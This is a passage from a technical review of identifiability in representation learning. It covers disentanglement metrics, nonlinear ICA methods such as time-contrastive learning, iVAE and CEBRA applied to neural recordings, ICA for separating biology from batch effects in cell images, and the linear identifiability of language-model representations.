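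For DCI, let pᵢⱼ be the share of coordinate i's importance that goes to factor j. With d factors, the coordinate's score is

1 + (1/log d) Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ,

and the overall score is an average weighted by importance. With two factors, a coordinate with an 80–20 split scores only 0.28. R² measures whether the information is present, and the other two scores measure whether it is in separate coordinates. A paper that reports only one score can therefore easily be misread. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study by Locatello and colleagues, the metrics also disagreed in systematic ways.

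Joshi, Saulus and colleagues found 62 papers on related methods from 2020 to 2025, of which 25 relied on MCC, nine on R² and two on DCI. They tested the scores on representations they had constructed by formula, so that poor training could not explain a wrong score.

As noted earlier, MCC can be high for mixed representations when the true factors are correlated. For example, take two factors with variance 1 and correlation ρ, and a representation that consists of z₁ + 0.5z₂ and 0.5z₁ + z₂. Following their derivation, each coordinate correlates with its matched factor at

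(1 + 0.5ρ)/√(1.25 + ρ).

This gives an MCC of 0.89 when the factors are uncorrelated, 0.94 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.99 when ρ is 0.9, although the coordinates are equally mixed in all three cases. According to Joshi and colleagues, DCI made the opposite error in the experiments. It fell close to zero for mixed representations that retained all the information, which made them hard to distinguish from useless ones. But a low score for mixed representations is appropriate if the goal is to name individual coordinates.

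The scores also become unreliable when the number of coordinates differs from the number of factors or is large compared with the number of samples.

| Representation | Score | Result | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten independent factors, with the other nine missing | MCC | 1.0 | False positive |
| Every coordinate mixes the factors; 1.5, then 10 coordinates per factor | DCI | 0.42, rising to 0.80 | False positive |
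| Random noise, with half as many coordinates as samples | MCC | 0.83 | False positive |
| Each factor spread over its own 2, then 10 coordinates | MCC | 0.85, falling to 0.65 | False negative |

The last row includes representations that encode an angle by its sine and cosine. The sine and cosine together determine the angle, but neither correlates perfectly with it, so a one-to-one match gives too low a score. The DCI score stayed near 1 for these representations.

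Noise scores high because MCC searches for the best matches. With n samples, the correlation between two unrelated variables typically differs from zero by about 1/√n. Among m coordinates, the largest of these chance correlations is roughly √(2 log m / n), and somewhat higher in practice for small samples. Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend scoring a random representation of the same size as a baseline, and distrusting MCC when there are more than about 0.1 coordinates per sample. A network layer with 4,096 coordinates would need over 40,000 samples to stay below that threshold.

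These problems probably do not overturn the findings of Locatello and colleagues, because they used six metrics and standard benchmarks for disentanglement vary the factors independently. But factors in real images are often correlated, as when larger animals tend to appear in open landscapes. Joshi and colleagues recommend R² for correlated factors because it doesn't reward the correlation. However, R² also gives a perfect score to the sum and difference of the factors, so it can't show that a network has found the factors separately.

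## Recordings of neurons analysed with time or behaviour as a guide

Independence under several different conditions can identify sources that a nonlinear function has mixed, even though independence alone does not. Neuroscientists usually know when they took each measurement, and often what the animal was doing at the time. Time or behaviour can therefore serve as an auxiliary variable. It helps if it changes the distributions of the sources, because the recovered coordinates must then be independent at every value of the variable.

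The pictures of bars show why. When both lengths varied evenly between 0 and 1, the total length was independent of a second coordinate, which equals the red bar's share of the total for totals up to 1. Now suppose the red bar is never longer than 0.5 in a second set of pictures. When the total is 0.4, the second coordinate can still be anything from 0 to 1, but when the total is 1, it can't exceed 0.5. The second coordinate therefore depends on the total in this set, while the two lengths are independent in both sets, so we can reject the total and the second coordinate as the sources. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain the general result in the same way, saying that each new segment of the data adds its own constraints.

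### Telling one stretch of time from another

*Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) turned this idea into a method with a proof. The method cuts a recording into segments and trains a neural network to identify which segment each moment came from. The network's last hidden layer computes n features, h(x), and a linear classifier uses them to choose the segment. After training, the researcher discards the classifier and applies linear ICA to the features.

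The proof assumes n independent sources s and n signals x = f(s), where f is smooth and has an inverse g. In segment τ, source i has the log density

log p_τ(sᵢ) = λᵢ(τ) q(sᵢ) − log Z(λᵢ(τ)).

The function q stays fixed, λᵢ(τ) changes between segments, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With q(s) = −s²/2, for example, the source is Gaussian with variance 1/λᵢ(τ), so it varies less in some segments than in others.

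The log density of the signals also involves the Jacobian of g, which is its matrix of derivatives Jg:

log p_τ(x) = Σᵢ λᵢ(τ) q(gᵢ(x)) + log |det Jg(x)| − Σᵢ log Z(λᵢ(τ)).

The Jacobian term is a problem because it depends on the unknown mixing. But it is the same in every segment, so it disappears when we subtract the log density of the first segment:

log p_τ(x) − log p₁(x) = Σᵢ [λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1)] q(sᵢ) + constant.

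The constant depends on the segment but not on x. If the segments are equally long, the left side is also the log odds that x came from segment τ rather than segment 1. The classifier computes these log odds as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the two must be equal, and collecting the equations for all segments gives

L q(s) = W h(x) + β.

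The rows of L contain the differences λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1), and the rows of W contain the classifier's weights. If the columns of L are linearly independent, we can solve for q(s):

q(s) = A h(x) + d,

where A is invertible. The features are therefore a linear mixture of q(s₁), …, q(sₙ), which linear ICA can separate. This works even if the sources are Gaussian within each segment, because q has an upper limit and so q(sᵢ) can't be Gaussian.

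A case with two Gaussian sources and three segments shows what the network has to learn.

| Segment | λ₁ | λ₂ | Log odds against segment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.55 − s₁² |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.35 − s₂²/2 |

The network must compute s₁² to distinguish segment 2 from segment 1 as well as possible, and s₂² to do the same for segments 3 and 1. Suppose instead that the two sources always changed together, with both λs equal to 2 in segment 2 and 3 in segment 3. The log odds would then depend only on s₁² + s₂², which doesn't change when we rotate the sources, so we would have the same rotation problem as in factor analysis.

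The example also shows that the method recovers only q(sᵢ), here a square, which gives a source's distance from zero but not its sign. Hyvärinen and Morioka prove that the sign is recoverable in principle when q depends only on the size of s and changes steadily with it. Because the mixing is invertible, the points where sᵢ = 0 divide the space of signals into two halves, one of which we can call positive and the other negative. They warn that this may be very difficult in practice.

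Each assumption has a specific job in the proof, and each can fail in a real recording.

| Assumption | Why the proof needs it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The sources are independent within each segment | The log density is then a sum with one term per source | One brain region drives another |
| The mixing is smooth, invertible and the same throughout | The Jacobian terms cancel | An electrode moves |
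| Each source's density changes only through λᵢ(τ) | The log odds are then linear in q(sᵢ) | A distribution changes shape in some other way |
| There are as many features as sources | A is then square and invertible | Nobody knows the number of sources |
| There are at least n + 1 segments, and the sources change in different ways | We can solve for q(s) | Arousal changes all the sources together |
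| The sources are also independent over the whole recording | Linear ICA can separate the q(sᵢ) | Two sources tend to be strong in the same segments |
| Data are unlimited and training is perfect | The classifier's log odds are correct | The recording is short |

Hyvärinen and Morioka relax the fourth assumption slightly. They allow fewer features than signals if the distributions of the remaining sources never change.

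They tested the method on 20 simulated sources mixed by neural networks. It recovered q(sᵢ) reasonably well from nonlinear mixtures, where the three rival methods failed, although its accuracy fell as they added mixing layers. They also trained it on MEG recordings of nine people at rest. A linear classifier then used the features to tell whether the same people, in other sessions, were receiving sounds, images, touch or no stimulation. The classifier was more accurate with these features than with those from rival methods.

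The classifier's accuracy shows that the features are useful, but not that the method separated the sources. Hyvärinen and Morioka point out that once the features are uncorrelated with equal variance, the final ICA step only rotates them, which does not affect the classifier's accuracy.

### From time segments to other auxiliary variables

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) generalised the result from time segments to almost any extra observation u, such as a class label. Its identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE) assumes that the latent variables are independent given u, and learns how their distributions depend on u. The model allows for noise and for fewer latent variables than observed signals, and doesn't need the latent variables to be independent over the whole recording.

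If k functions like q describe how each of the n latent variables changes, the theorem requires at least nk + 1 values of u with sufficiently varied effects. For example, five latent variables whose means and variances both change require at least 11 values of u. Under some further smoothness conditions, every perfect fit then recovers the latent variables up to their order and a separate transformation of each one.

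One important exception is when the latent variables are Gaussian and u changes only their means. We can then rotate the latent variables and their means together without changing the predictions. So if an animal's behaviour changes only the mean of each latent variable, knowing the behaviour doesn't determine the axes.

In simulations with five sources, iVAE's mean correlation with the true sources was above 0.95, while three VAEs without the auxiliary variable failed to recover them. Khemakhem and colleagues had varied the sources independently, so correlation between the sources does not explain the high score. They also found that time-contrastive learning can fail when the mean of one signal differs so much between segments that a network can classify the segments without unmixing anything. In their test, it classified the segments accurately but did not recover the sources. iVAE recovered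 them because it has to model the whole distribution of the signals.

As a check on real data, iVAE and time-contrastive learning were both used to infer from fMRI scans which parts of the hippocampal region influence one another. Both methods inferred some direct connections that anatomy rules out. iVAE's two errors could be explained as indirect effects, but those of time-contrastive learning could not.

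The published paper also claimed identifiability for discrete observations. Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim, although their simulations suggest that recovery is possible. This matters for neuroscience because counts of a neuron's electrical impulses, or spikes, are discrete.

### CEBRA and rats on a track

The best-known application to recordings of neurons is CEBRA, which Schneider, Lee and Mathis (2023) introduced in *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis*. It uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs for some pairs of inputs and different outputs for others. For each moment x, CEBRA picks one positive example y₊ and many negative examples y₁, …, yₙ. It then minimises the average of

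−ψ(x, y₊) + log Σᵢ exp ψ(x, yᵢ), with ψ(x, y) = f(x)·f(y)/c.

Here f is the network, which usually scales its output to length 1, and c is a constant called the temperature. The output for x is called its embedding. The loss is low when this embedding is close to that of the positive example and far from those of the negative examples.

Researchers control what CEBRA learns by choosing the positive examples. In the time version, the positive example is a moment shortly after x. In the behaviour version, it is a moment with similar behaviour, which may come from elsewhere in the recording. A hybrid version uses both.

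The 2022 preprint, *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis*, derives the best possible ψ. Write p(y|x) for the distribution of positive examples and q(y|x) for that of negative ones. The best ψ is

log p(y|x) − log q(y|x) + C(x),

where C can be any function of x. CEBRA therefore also learns a difference between two log densities, and the Jacobian cancels as it does in time-contrastive learning.

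Schneider and colleagues tested CEBRA on recordings from the hippocampus, where many neurons are active only when an animal is in a particular place. The recordings came from four rats running back and forth along a 1.6-metre track, with 48 to 120 neurons recorded in each. They compared CEBRA with methods including UMAP and t-SNE, which are popular for plotting high-dimensional data, and their own improved version of pi-VAE, an identifiable VAE for neural activity.

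They measured consistency by fitting a linear regression from one embedding to another and calculating R². To compare repeated runs, they trained each method ten times on the same data. To compare rats, which had different neurons and ran at different speeds, they first averaged each embedding within 100 sections of track for each running direction. CEBRA was more consistent than the other methods in both comparisons.

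CEBRA also decoded the rats' position more accurately, with a median error of about 5 cm, compared with 12 cm for the published pi-VAE and 11 cm for the improved version. As a control, Schneider and colleagues shuffled the position and direction labels over time and retrained CEBRA. The embedding lost its structure, and the median error rose from 5.8 to 44.7 cm. Guessing a random point on a track of this length would give a median error of about 47 cm if the rat spent equal time everywhere.

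### What the consistency of CEBRA does and doesn't establish

Two perfectly trained CEBRA models agree up to an invertible linear map, provided their embeddings vary in enough directions. This is statistical identifiability up to linear maps, so a neuroscientist should not interpret distances or a single axis in a CEBRA plot without further evidence.

Recovering the true latent variables requires stronger assumptions. The variables must be uniformly distributed, and how they change from one moment to the next must match the similarity measure. For example, measuring similarity by squared distance assumes normally distributed changes. Even then, CEBRA recovers the variables only up to a linear map, possibly with a shift. The preprint describes a more flexible similarity measure that would recover them up to reordering and a separate transformation of each variable, but the experiments did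 not use it.

When researchers train CEBRA with behaviour, they choose the distribution of positive examples themselves, so they can easily satisfy the assumptions. But CEBRA then recovers the variable they supplied as a label. If position labels produce an embedding that looks like the track, we learn that the neurons carry information about position, but not whether the hippocampus uses position itself or some function of position and speed.

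Shared labels may also explain part of the agreement between rats. They can't explain all of it, because pi-VAE received labels too and was less consistent. The time version is better evidence, because it was trained without position labels and still produced an embedding that resembled the track. Smoothness over time could create a false loop, but it would not by itself bring together moments from different laps.

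In another test, Schneider and colleagues used recordings from mice watching a film, with visual features of each frame as labels. Embeddings from different sets of neurons in the primary visual cortex agreed better with each other than with embeddings from other visual areas. If the labels alone had determined the shape of every embedding, the embeddings should have agreed equally well within and between areas.

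The shuffled-label control has the same weakness as the shuffling discussed for principal components, because it also destroys the smoothness of the labels. A stricter control would shift the whole sequence of labels in time. *Dyadic Neural Dynamics* (2025), which applied CEBRA in social neuroscience, used a shift as well as separate shuffles of the neural and behavioural data.

### Later uses and criticisms

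Researchers have since applied CEBRA to many other kinds of data. *Psychedelics align brain activity with context* used the time version on human fMRI scans. *Vulnerability of short-term memory in a mouse model of Alzheimer's disease* trained separate models with the stimulus, with the animal's choice and with no behavioural label to see how distractions affected activity during a delay.

Some later studies guard against simply recovering the labels that were used to train the embedding. *Mid-superior temporal sulcus encodes spatial context and behavioral state*, a study of freely moving macaques, trained one model without the animals' height and based its claims about height only on that model. It also divided each session into five continuous blocks separated by two-second gaps, and tested each model on a block left out of its training.

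Gaps between the training and test data matter because neighbouring moments are so alike. *Food and water intake are regulated by distinct central amygdala circuits* instead split the data at random, with 70% for training a decoder and 30% for testing it. A test moment could then fall right next to a training moment, which may make the decoder look more accurate than it is. The study also decoded behaviour across animals, which avoids this problem.

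Decoding one of two correlated labels requires a control for the other. An animal that has seen more evidence for turning left usually also chooses left, so a decoder that seems to decode the evidence may be decoding only the choice. *Neural circuit models for evidence accumulation through choice-selective sequences* compared its CEBRA decoder with five shuffles that controlled for choice. This is the right comparison, but with only five shuffles, the real data would beat all of them by chance one time in six.

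In *neuro2voc* (2025), which decoded vocalisations from neural activity, CEBRA produced a circular embedding even when trained on shuffled data. The study takes the circle as a sign that CEBRA captured the transitions between syllables. But if shuffling removed the order of the syllables, the circle might partly reflect CEBRA's tendency to spread points over a sphere. The study also had to remove silent periods first, because vocalisations begin spontaneously and lack the clear boundaries of trials.

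Other criticisms concern what CEBRA leaves out. *BRAID* (2025) notes that it uses only a short window of activity at a time and does not model how one brain state leads to the next. *BAND* tested whether this matters when animals correct a movement midway. CEBRA captured some of the corrections but added rapid fluctuations absent from the real movement. For one rhythm in the corrections, the similarity between the true and predicted phase was 0.66, compared with 0.83 for BAND, which models the dynamics as well as the behaviour. An identifiable model can therefore still miss part of what the neurons encode.

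*BrainWideBench* (2026), a benchmark of recordings from many brain regions, found that the behaviour version often made results worse on tasks that require one prediction for a whole sequence. It also left out the version of CEBRA that trains on several sessions together, because there was no standard way to transfer such a model to a new session. Schneider and colleagues adapted a model trained on three rats to the fourth, but they had to train it further on the fourth rat's recordings.

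### When a recovered feature is still unreadable

Labels make some features easy to name, because a researcher can colour the embedding by position and see the track. Features learned without labels are harder to name, and Hyvärinen and colleagues suggest that their main use may be as the biomarkers mentioned earlier or in transferring what a model has learned to new people.

For these uses, it matters which changes the theory does not rule out. Suppose a clinic diagnoses a disease when one coordinate falls below a threshold. If the model is identifiable only up to linear maps, refitting it may turn that coordinate into a mixture of several, but the clinic could still apply its rule to the right weighted sum of the new coordinates. If the model recovers only the square of each source, the rule fails because unusually low and unusually high values look the same.

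Hyvärinen and colleagues describe work by Zhu and colleagues, who learned components from a large general dataset of brain recordings and found them very useful for training a simple linear classifier on a smaller dataset. But Hyvärinen and colleagues acknowledge that such results don't conclusively show that identifiability made the components useful. A linear classifier would have done equally well with any invertible linear mixture of them.

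Tracing a feature back to individual neurons can make it easier to interpret. *Deep neurobehavioral phenotyping uncovers neural fingerprints of locomotor deficits in Parkinson's disease* calculated importance scores for the inputs to its CEBRA models, which included 108 neural measurements. Such scores can show which inputs a model relies on, but they come with no proof that they match how the brain produced the data.

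*Time-series attribution maps with regularized contrastive learning* (Schneider, González Laiz and colleagues, 2025) presents xCEBRA, a method intended to provide such a guarantee. An attribution map is a table of how strongly each neuron is connected to each latent variable. xCEBRA is designed to recover the Jacobian of the process that generated the data. Each entry of the Jacobian measures how much one neuron's activity changes when one latent variable changes.

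Measuring how much the network's output changes with one neuron's activity can be misleading, because the output for a latent variable can depend on a neuron that does not respond to that variable. Suppose neuron 1 follows only the first latent variable, so x₁ = z₁, and neuron 2 follows both, so x₂ = z₁ + z₂. A perfect network would compute z₂ as x₂ − x₁. Its output for z₂ therefore depends on neuron 1, but it uses neuron 1 only to subtract z₁ from neuron 2's activity. Inverting the matrix of the network's derivatives gives the dependence of the neurons on the latent variables, with a zero for neuron 1's dependence on z₂. The Inverted Neuron Gradient, the part of xCEBRA that calculates the map, is based on this inversion.

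The zeros still depend on the choice of axes. If we rotate the two latent variables by 45 degrees, neuron 1's entries change from 1 and 0 to 0.71 and −0.71, and the neuron appears to respond to both variables. A map of single neurons is therefore only as reliable as the labels or assumptions used to separate the latent variables.

On synthetic data, where the true connections were known, xCEBRA reliably distinguished zero from non-zero entries and significantly outperformed earlier methods. For real recordings, an experimenter could test a map by silencing the neurons it assigns to a feature and checking whether the corresponding behaviour changes. Even a correct map would show only which neurons are involved, and a feature that draws on hundreds of them may remain hard to describe.

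## Cell images and the separation of biological from laboratory variation

iVAE and CEBRA use an auxiliary variable to separate sources. Biologists who photograph cells can't do this for every source of technical variation, because they can't record everything that differs between one experiment and the next. Nelson and colleagues therefore tried to separate biological from technical variation using only the images. They combined ICA with a theorem about decoders that roughly preserve distances.

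### Plates, stains and batch effects

In cell imaging experiments, biologists grow cells in the wells of a plastic plate and disable a gene or add a drug in each well. They then stain and photograph the cells. The most common version, Cell Painting, uses six dyes to show eight parts of the cell, such as the nucleus and the mitochondria. A neural network turns each image into a representation, and researchers compare representations to find, for example, drugs that act in similar ways.

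Images also differ for reasons unrelated to the treatment. A microscope's lamp may be brighter one day, or a stain more concentrated. Images from laboratories with different microscopes differ even more. Arevalo, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating batch correction methods for image-based cell profiling*, call these differences batch effects.

Networks easily pick up differences between experiments. In *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning*, Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers on the representations of a large network for cell images. One classifier identified which of 272 experiments a well came from with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 0.4% for guessing. Another identified which of 1,138 gene-silencing treatments the cells had received with 51.6% accuracy. A feature that seems to reflect the effect of a gene may therefore partly reflect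 when the experiment took place.

### Decoders that preserve distances

Syrota and colleagues proved that equally good fits give the same distances measured through the decoder. If the decoder preserves distances, the distances within the representation must also be the same across fits. Two sets of points with the same pairwise distances can differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a shift.

Real decoders preserve distances only roughly. Nelson and colleagues assume that, for nearby points z and z′, the decoder g satisfies

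‖z − z′‖/(1 + L) ≤ ‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ (1 + L)‖z − z′‖.

A function with this property is called locally bi-Lipschitz. If L is 0, the decoder preserves small distances exactly.

Suppose two fits have encoders f and f′ and decoders g and g′, and give the same outputs. The map g′⁻¹ ∘ g then turns the first representation into the second. It passes through two decoders, so it stretches or shrinks distances by a factor of at most (1 + L)². If the representations fill a convex region of diameter Δ, no distance changes by more than (2L + L²)Δ. A theorem from geometry then guarantees a rigid motion U, made up of rotations, reflections and shifts, for which

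‖f′(x) − U(f(x))‖ ≤ c √(2L + L²) Δ.

The constant c depends only on the number of dimensions.

This assumption excludes the rotation that made VAEs unidentifiable, in which the angle varied with a point's length. In the earlier example, the angle was 90 degrees times the length. At length 1, that rotation stretches some small steps by a factor of 2.06 and shrinks others to 0.49 of their size, so if the original decoder preserved distances, the rotated one would not.

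The bound is very loose. In three dimensions c is about 18.8, so even with L = 0.01 the permitted error is 2.7 times the diameter of the representation. To guarantee an error below 10% of the diameter, L would have to be about 0.000014. The theorem explains why decoders with a smaller L should agree better, but we need experiments to measure how well real networks agree.

Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of small autoencoders on handwritten digits and varied how much the decoders could stretch distances. Pairs whose decoders could stretch distances less matched more closely after the best rotation, even when they reconstructed the digits poorly.

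The method is to train an ordinary autoencoder, whiten its representations and apply linear ICA, which was designed to find the rotation that remains. Nelson and colleagues prove that small disagreements between fits stay small after these steps, provided ICA has a clear best solution.

They also tried this on two separately trained masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden patches of an image. After they matched the features one to one, the average disagreement was 19.7% of the largest distance between any two representations. The best rotation, found by comparing the two models, reduced this to 10.9%. ICA, applied to each model separately, reduced it to 14.5%, which is 59% of the improvement from the best rotation. The best linear map reduced it to 3.6%. A linear map has more freedom than a rotation, and they measured the errors on the data used to fit it, but the gap between 10.9%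 and 3.6% suggests that the models differed by some stretching as well as a rotation.

### Agreement between runs and recovery of the truth

For the recovered features to match the factors that generated the images, the recipe needs further assumptions.

| Assumption | Needed for | Can researchers check it on cell images? |
|---|---|---|
| All optimal fits give the same outputs | Agreement | Squared error has a unique best output, but real training may not reach it |
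| The decoder is smooth and one-to-one, and stretches distances little | Agreement | Partly, by measuring the stretching at a sample of points |
| The representations fill a convex region | Agreement | Hard in many dimensions; gaps between groups of cells would violate it |
| ICA has one clear best solution | Agreement of single features | Partly, by repeating ICA from different starting points |
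| The true factors are independent and non-Gaussian | Truth | Not directly, because nobody observes the factors |
| The true factors change the images without much stretching | Truth | No, for the same reason |
| The autoencoder reconstructs images perfectly | Truth | Yes, and masked autoencoders fail |

A masked autoencoder can't determine exactly what is behind a hidden patch. Its best output is the average of everything that could be there, which is blurred but unique. A unique best output is enough for separate training runs to agree, but not for the theorem about recovering the true factors. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their theory does not cover recovery under imperfect reconstruction, yet they present their microscopy experiment with a masked autoencoder as an application of that theorem. The evidence that the features are biological therefore has to come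 from the experiment itself.

Independence is also doubtful. Some plates in the experiment contained only untreated cells, so knowing the plate gives some information about the treatment.

The assumption about stretching holds for some simple pictures. If a white square slides across a black background, each small step changes the same number of pixels, so the pictures preserve distances up to a constant factor. If the square can also grow, this is only roughly true, because moving a square that is four times as wide changes the picture twice as much. It is unclear whether anything similar holds for cells, since a treatment that kills most of them might change an image far more than one that alters their mitochondria.

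On four image benchmarks with known factors, the recipe had an average modularity of 0.65. Modularity measures how far each coordinate encodes only one factor. The same autoencoder without ICA scored 0.39, and β-VAE, a standard disentanglement method, scored 0.59. But ICA barely helped on the one benchmark of real photographs, where modularity rose from 0.42 to 0.44. Nelson and colleagues also list scores for QLAE, a method with discrete latent variables, which average 0.76. They used the known factors to choose each method's training settings, which biologists usually can't do.

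### Detecting six disabled genes

The microscopy experiment used OpenPhenom, a large, openly available masked autoencoder for cell images, and the RxRx3-core dataset. According to *Progress and new challenges in image-based profiling* (2025), this dataset covers 222,601 wells of human endothelial cells, with 736 gene knock-outs and 1,674 compounds at eight doses each.

For each of six genes, Nelson and colleagues trained classifiers to tell cells with that gene disabled from 22,062 untreated controls. They ran six experiments each for MTOR and PLK1, using different CRISPR guides, the molecules that direct the cut in the DNA. They used one guide for each of the other genes. The classifiers were gradient-boosted decision trees, tested on plates left out of their training. The main text describes training on 80% of the plates and testing on the rest, while the appendix describes training on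 one plate and testing on all the others.

They compared the raw features with three whitened versions: one unrotated, one rotated by ICA and one rotated at random. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a classifier scores a random treated example higher than a random control. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Gene | Raw | Whitened | Whitened + ICA | Whitened + random rotation |
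|---|---|---|---|---|
| CYP11B1 | 0.663 | 0.692 | 0.709 | 0.678 |
| EIF3H | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.749 | 0.725 |
| HCK | 0.670 | 0.693 | 0.711 | 0.668 |
| MTOR | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.705 | 0.679 |
| PLK1 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.815 | 0.792 |
| SRC | 0.660 | 0.694 | 0.706 | 0.676 |

ICA gave the best result for every gene. On average, its score was 0.015 higher than whitening alone and 0.030 higher than a random rotation. For MTOR, the classifier ranked the treated example higher in 705 of every 1,000 pairs with ICA, up from 690. The standard errors were 0.003, so this gain is probably real. For PLK1, the gain was only 0.004, with standard errors of 0.002, and could be due to chance. The six results are also not fully independent, because they share the same controls.

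The random rotation is a useful control because all three whitened versions contain the same information and differ only in how easily a decision tree can use it. A tree splits the data on one feature at a time, so it can detect an effect that lies along a single coordinate with one split, but needs many splits if the effect is spread over 50 coordinates. The higher scores therefore suggest that ICA's axes line up better with the effects of disabling these genes. Whitening itself probably helped for the same reason, because it rotates the features onto their principal components. It also rescales them, but rescaling single features makes no difference to a tree.

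Nelson and colleagues also compared classifiers that used only the most important quarter of the features with classifiers that used only the rest. The first group's AUROC was higher by 16% for the raw features, 33% after whitening, 39% after ICA and 29% after whitening followed by a random rotation. ICA concentrated the information about treatments in fewer features, although whitening and a random rotation produced more than half of the increase from 16% to 39%.

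These results don't establish the paper's claim that ICA separated biology from batch effects. The concentration measure doesn't involve the plates. A more direct test would be to try to identify the plate from the features that best predict the treatment, which should be difficult if the separation worked. It would also help to retrain OpenPhenom and check whether ICA returns the same features.

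The classifiers may also have relied on fairly crude biological effects. For each image, Nelson and colleagues used the representation of one small patch, from the top left corner of the first colour channel. Disabling PLK1 stops cells from dividing properly, so this patch may show empty background more often. Donhauser and colleagues found that the patches most closely aligned with a PLK1 feature in their own network contained no cells. The treatment does reduce the number of cells, but this reveals little about what the gene does.

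In *Same Encoder, Different Winner*, Treis, Moshkov and colleagues (2026) measured how much networks depend on a cell's surroundings. They fine-tuned OpenPhenom and two other networks on ordinary images and on images with everything outside the central cell blacked out. They then looked for wells with the same treatment among the ten nearest matches to a well from a held-out plate of RxRx3-core. OpenPhenom's score fell from 0.121 to 0.035 when they removed the surroundings. This drop suggests that some background signals carry over to new plates, although Treis and colleagues conclude that these signals are specific to a batch.

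Cell density is one such signal, and position on the plate may be another. Hayir, Crawford and Lu (2026) note in *MorphoHELM* that many experiments keep each treatment in the same position on every plate. In one of their datasets, all the networks did substantially worse when they could not match wells in the same position. Holding out whole plates, as Nelson and colleagues did, does not remove a position effect that recurs on every plate.

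### Looking for biological concepts with a sparse dictionary

Donhauser and colleagues looked for features with a visible meaning. They used dictionary learning, which expresses each representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Their set had 8,192 directions, and each image could use at most 100. In each of up to 20 rounds, the algorithm picks the five directions most closely aligned with what remains of the representation and subtracts their best-fitting combination.

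They first whitened the representations using statistics from untreated cells only. Suppose untreated cells vary with a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another. If a treatment shifts cells by 2 along both directions, the shifts become 0.2 and 2 after whitening, so the change that is unusual for untreated cells has more influence on the algorithm. This step uses the researchers' knowledge of which cells they left untreated.

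The batch effects remained after reconstruction. A classifier could identify the experiment almost as well from the reconstructed representations as from the originals. At a strict threshold, 11 features were selective for a particular batch and none for a particular genetic treatment, though many were selective for genetic treatments at a looser threshold.

The clearest example was a feature associated with disabling genes for adherens junctions, which hold neighbouring cells together. Images that strongly matched it showed small, bright, isolated cells. CRISPR doesn't affect every cell, so Donhauser and colleagues asked an expert to label the 124 cells in five images. The feature was weak at 27 of the 31 cells the expert judged to look untreated, and strong at all of the other 93. This is better evidence about what a feature responds to than a small gain in AUROC, because it compares cells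 in the same image. But the researchers chose this feature for its clear biological meaning, and it also responded to the empty background around isolated cells.

These tests measure how selective the features are and how much information they preserve, but not whether another run would find the same features. When two directions become too similar, the training procedure also resets one of them to a random value, which gives separate runs another way to diverge.

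Biologists already have features that don't raise this problem. CellProfiler, a standard program, measures properties that experts defined in advance, such as a cell's area or the texture of its nucleus. Donhauser and colleagues found that their learned features were almost as selective for genetic treatments as 964 CellProfiler features. The two sets tended to do well on the same treatments, with a correlation of 0.71. In *JUMP-lite*, Muñoz, Fredin Haslum and colleagues (2026) report that there is still no conclusive evidence that deep learning outperforms such measurements.

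### Correcting batch effects across laboratories

RxRx3-core is a fairly easy test of separating biology from batch effects, because its images come from a single, well-controlled laboratory. Arevalo and colleagues compared ten correction methods on the JUMP dataset, which they chose because several laboratories had produced it. Two methods that use batch labels, Harmony and Seurat RPCA, ranked in the top three in all five of their scenarios. But no method removed the batch effects adequately when the data covered thousands of compounds and several types of microscope.

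Whitening based on untreated cells was one of the ten, and it did not improve on basic preprocessing when the data came from several laboratories. Hayir and colleagues also found that whitening made results worse in most cases, although it had helped Nelson and colleagues with every gene. This is probably in part because Hayir and colleagues compared images by the similarity of their representations. Whitening gives every direction equal weight, including those that are mostly noise, and this equal weighting affects similarities much more than it affects decision trees. Whitening can also remove biological differences that overlap with batch effects.

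Removing batch effects doesn't necessarily reveal more biology. On RxRx3-core, Treis and colleagues found that Harmony raised the average score for mixing batches by 0.185 but left the score for preserving biology unchanged.

Results across laboratories remain poor. Hayir and colleagues tested whether networks, including OpenPhenom, could match drugs that work in the same way when the images came from different institutions. On one of their two measures, the share of drugs with significantly more correct matches than expected, no network did better than chance. Arevalo and colleagues did not include ICA among the ten methods they compared, and Nelson and colleagues tested it only on images from one laboratory, so it is unclear whether their procedure would improve results across laboratories.

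## Language models trained twice and the linear map between them

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Two training runs can produce models with quite different internal vectors. But if the models make exactly the same predictions and their vectors vary enough, an invertible linear map turns the last hidden layer's vectors in one model into those in the other. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved this in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* for a family of models that includes GPT-2, GPT-3 and many image classifiers.

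### From equal predictions to a linear map

The network turns a context x into a vector f(x) with d coordinates, and stores a vector g(y) for every token y. The score of a token is the product f(x)·g(y), and the model converts scores into probabilities with

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because Z(x) is the same for every token, it disappears when we compare each token with a reference token y₀:

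log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = (g(y) − g(y₀))·f(x).

Time-contrastive learning relied on a similar subtraction to remove the Jacobian. Now suppose a second model, with vectors f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities. The left side is then the same for both models, so

(g(y) − g(y₀))·f(x) = (g′(y) − g′(y₀))·f′(x).

Choose d tokens, and let the columns of a matrix L be their differences g(y) − g(y₀). Let L′ contain the same differences for the second model. The d equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and if both matrices are invertible,

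f(x) = A f′(x), with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

L and L′ do not depend on the context, so the same matrix A works for every context. The differences between token vectors are multiplied by the inverse transpose of A, which keeps every dot product the same.

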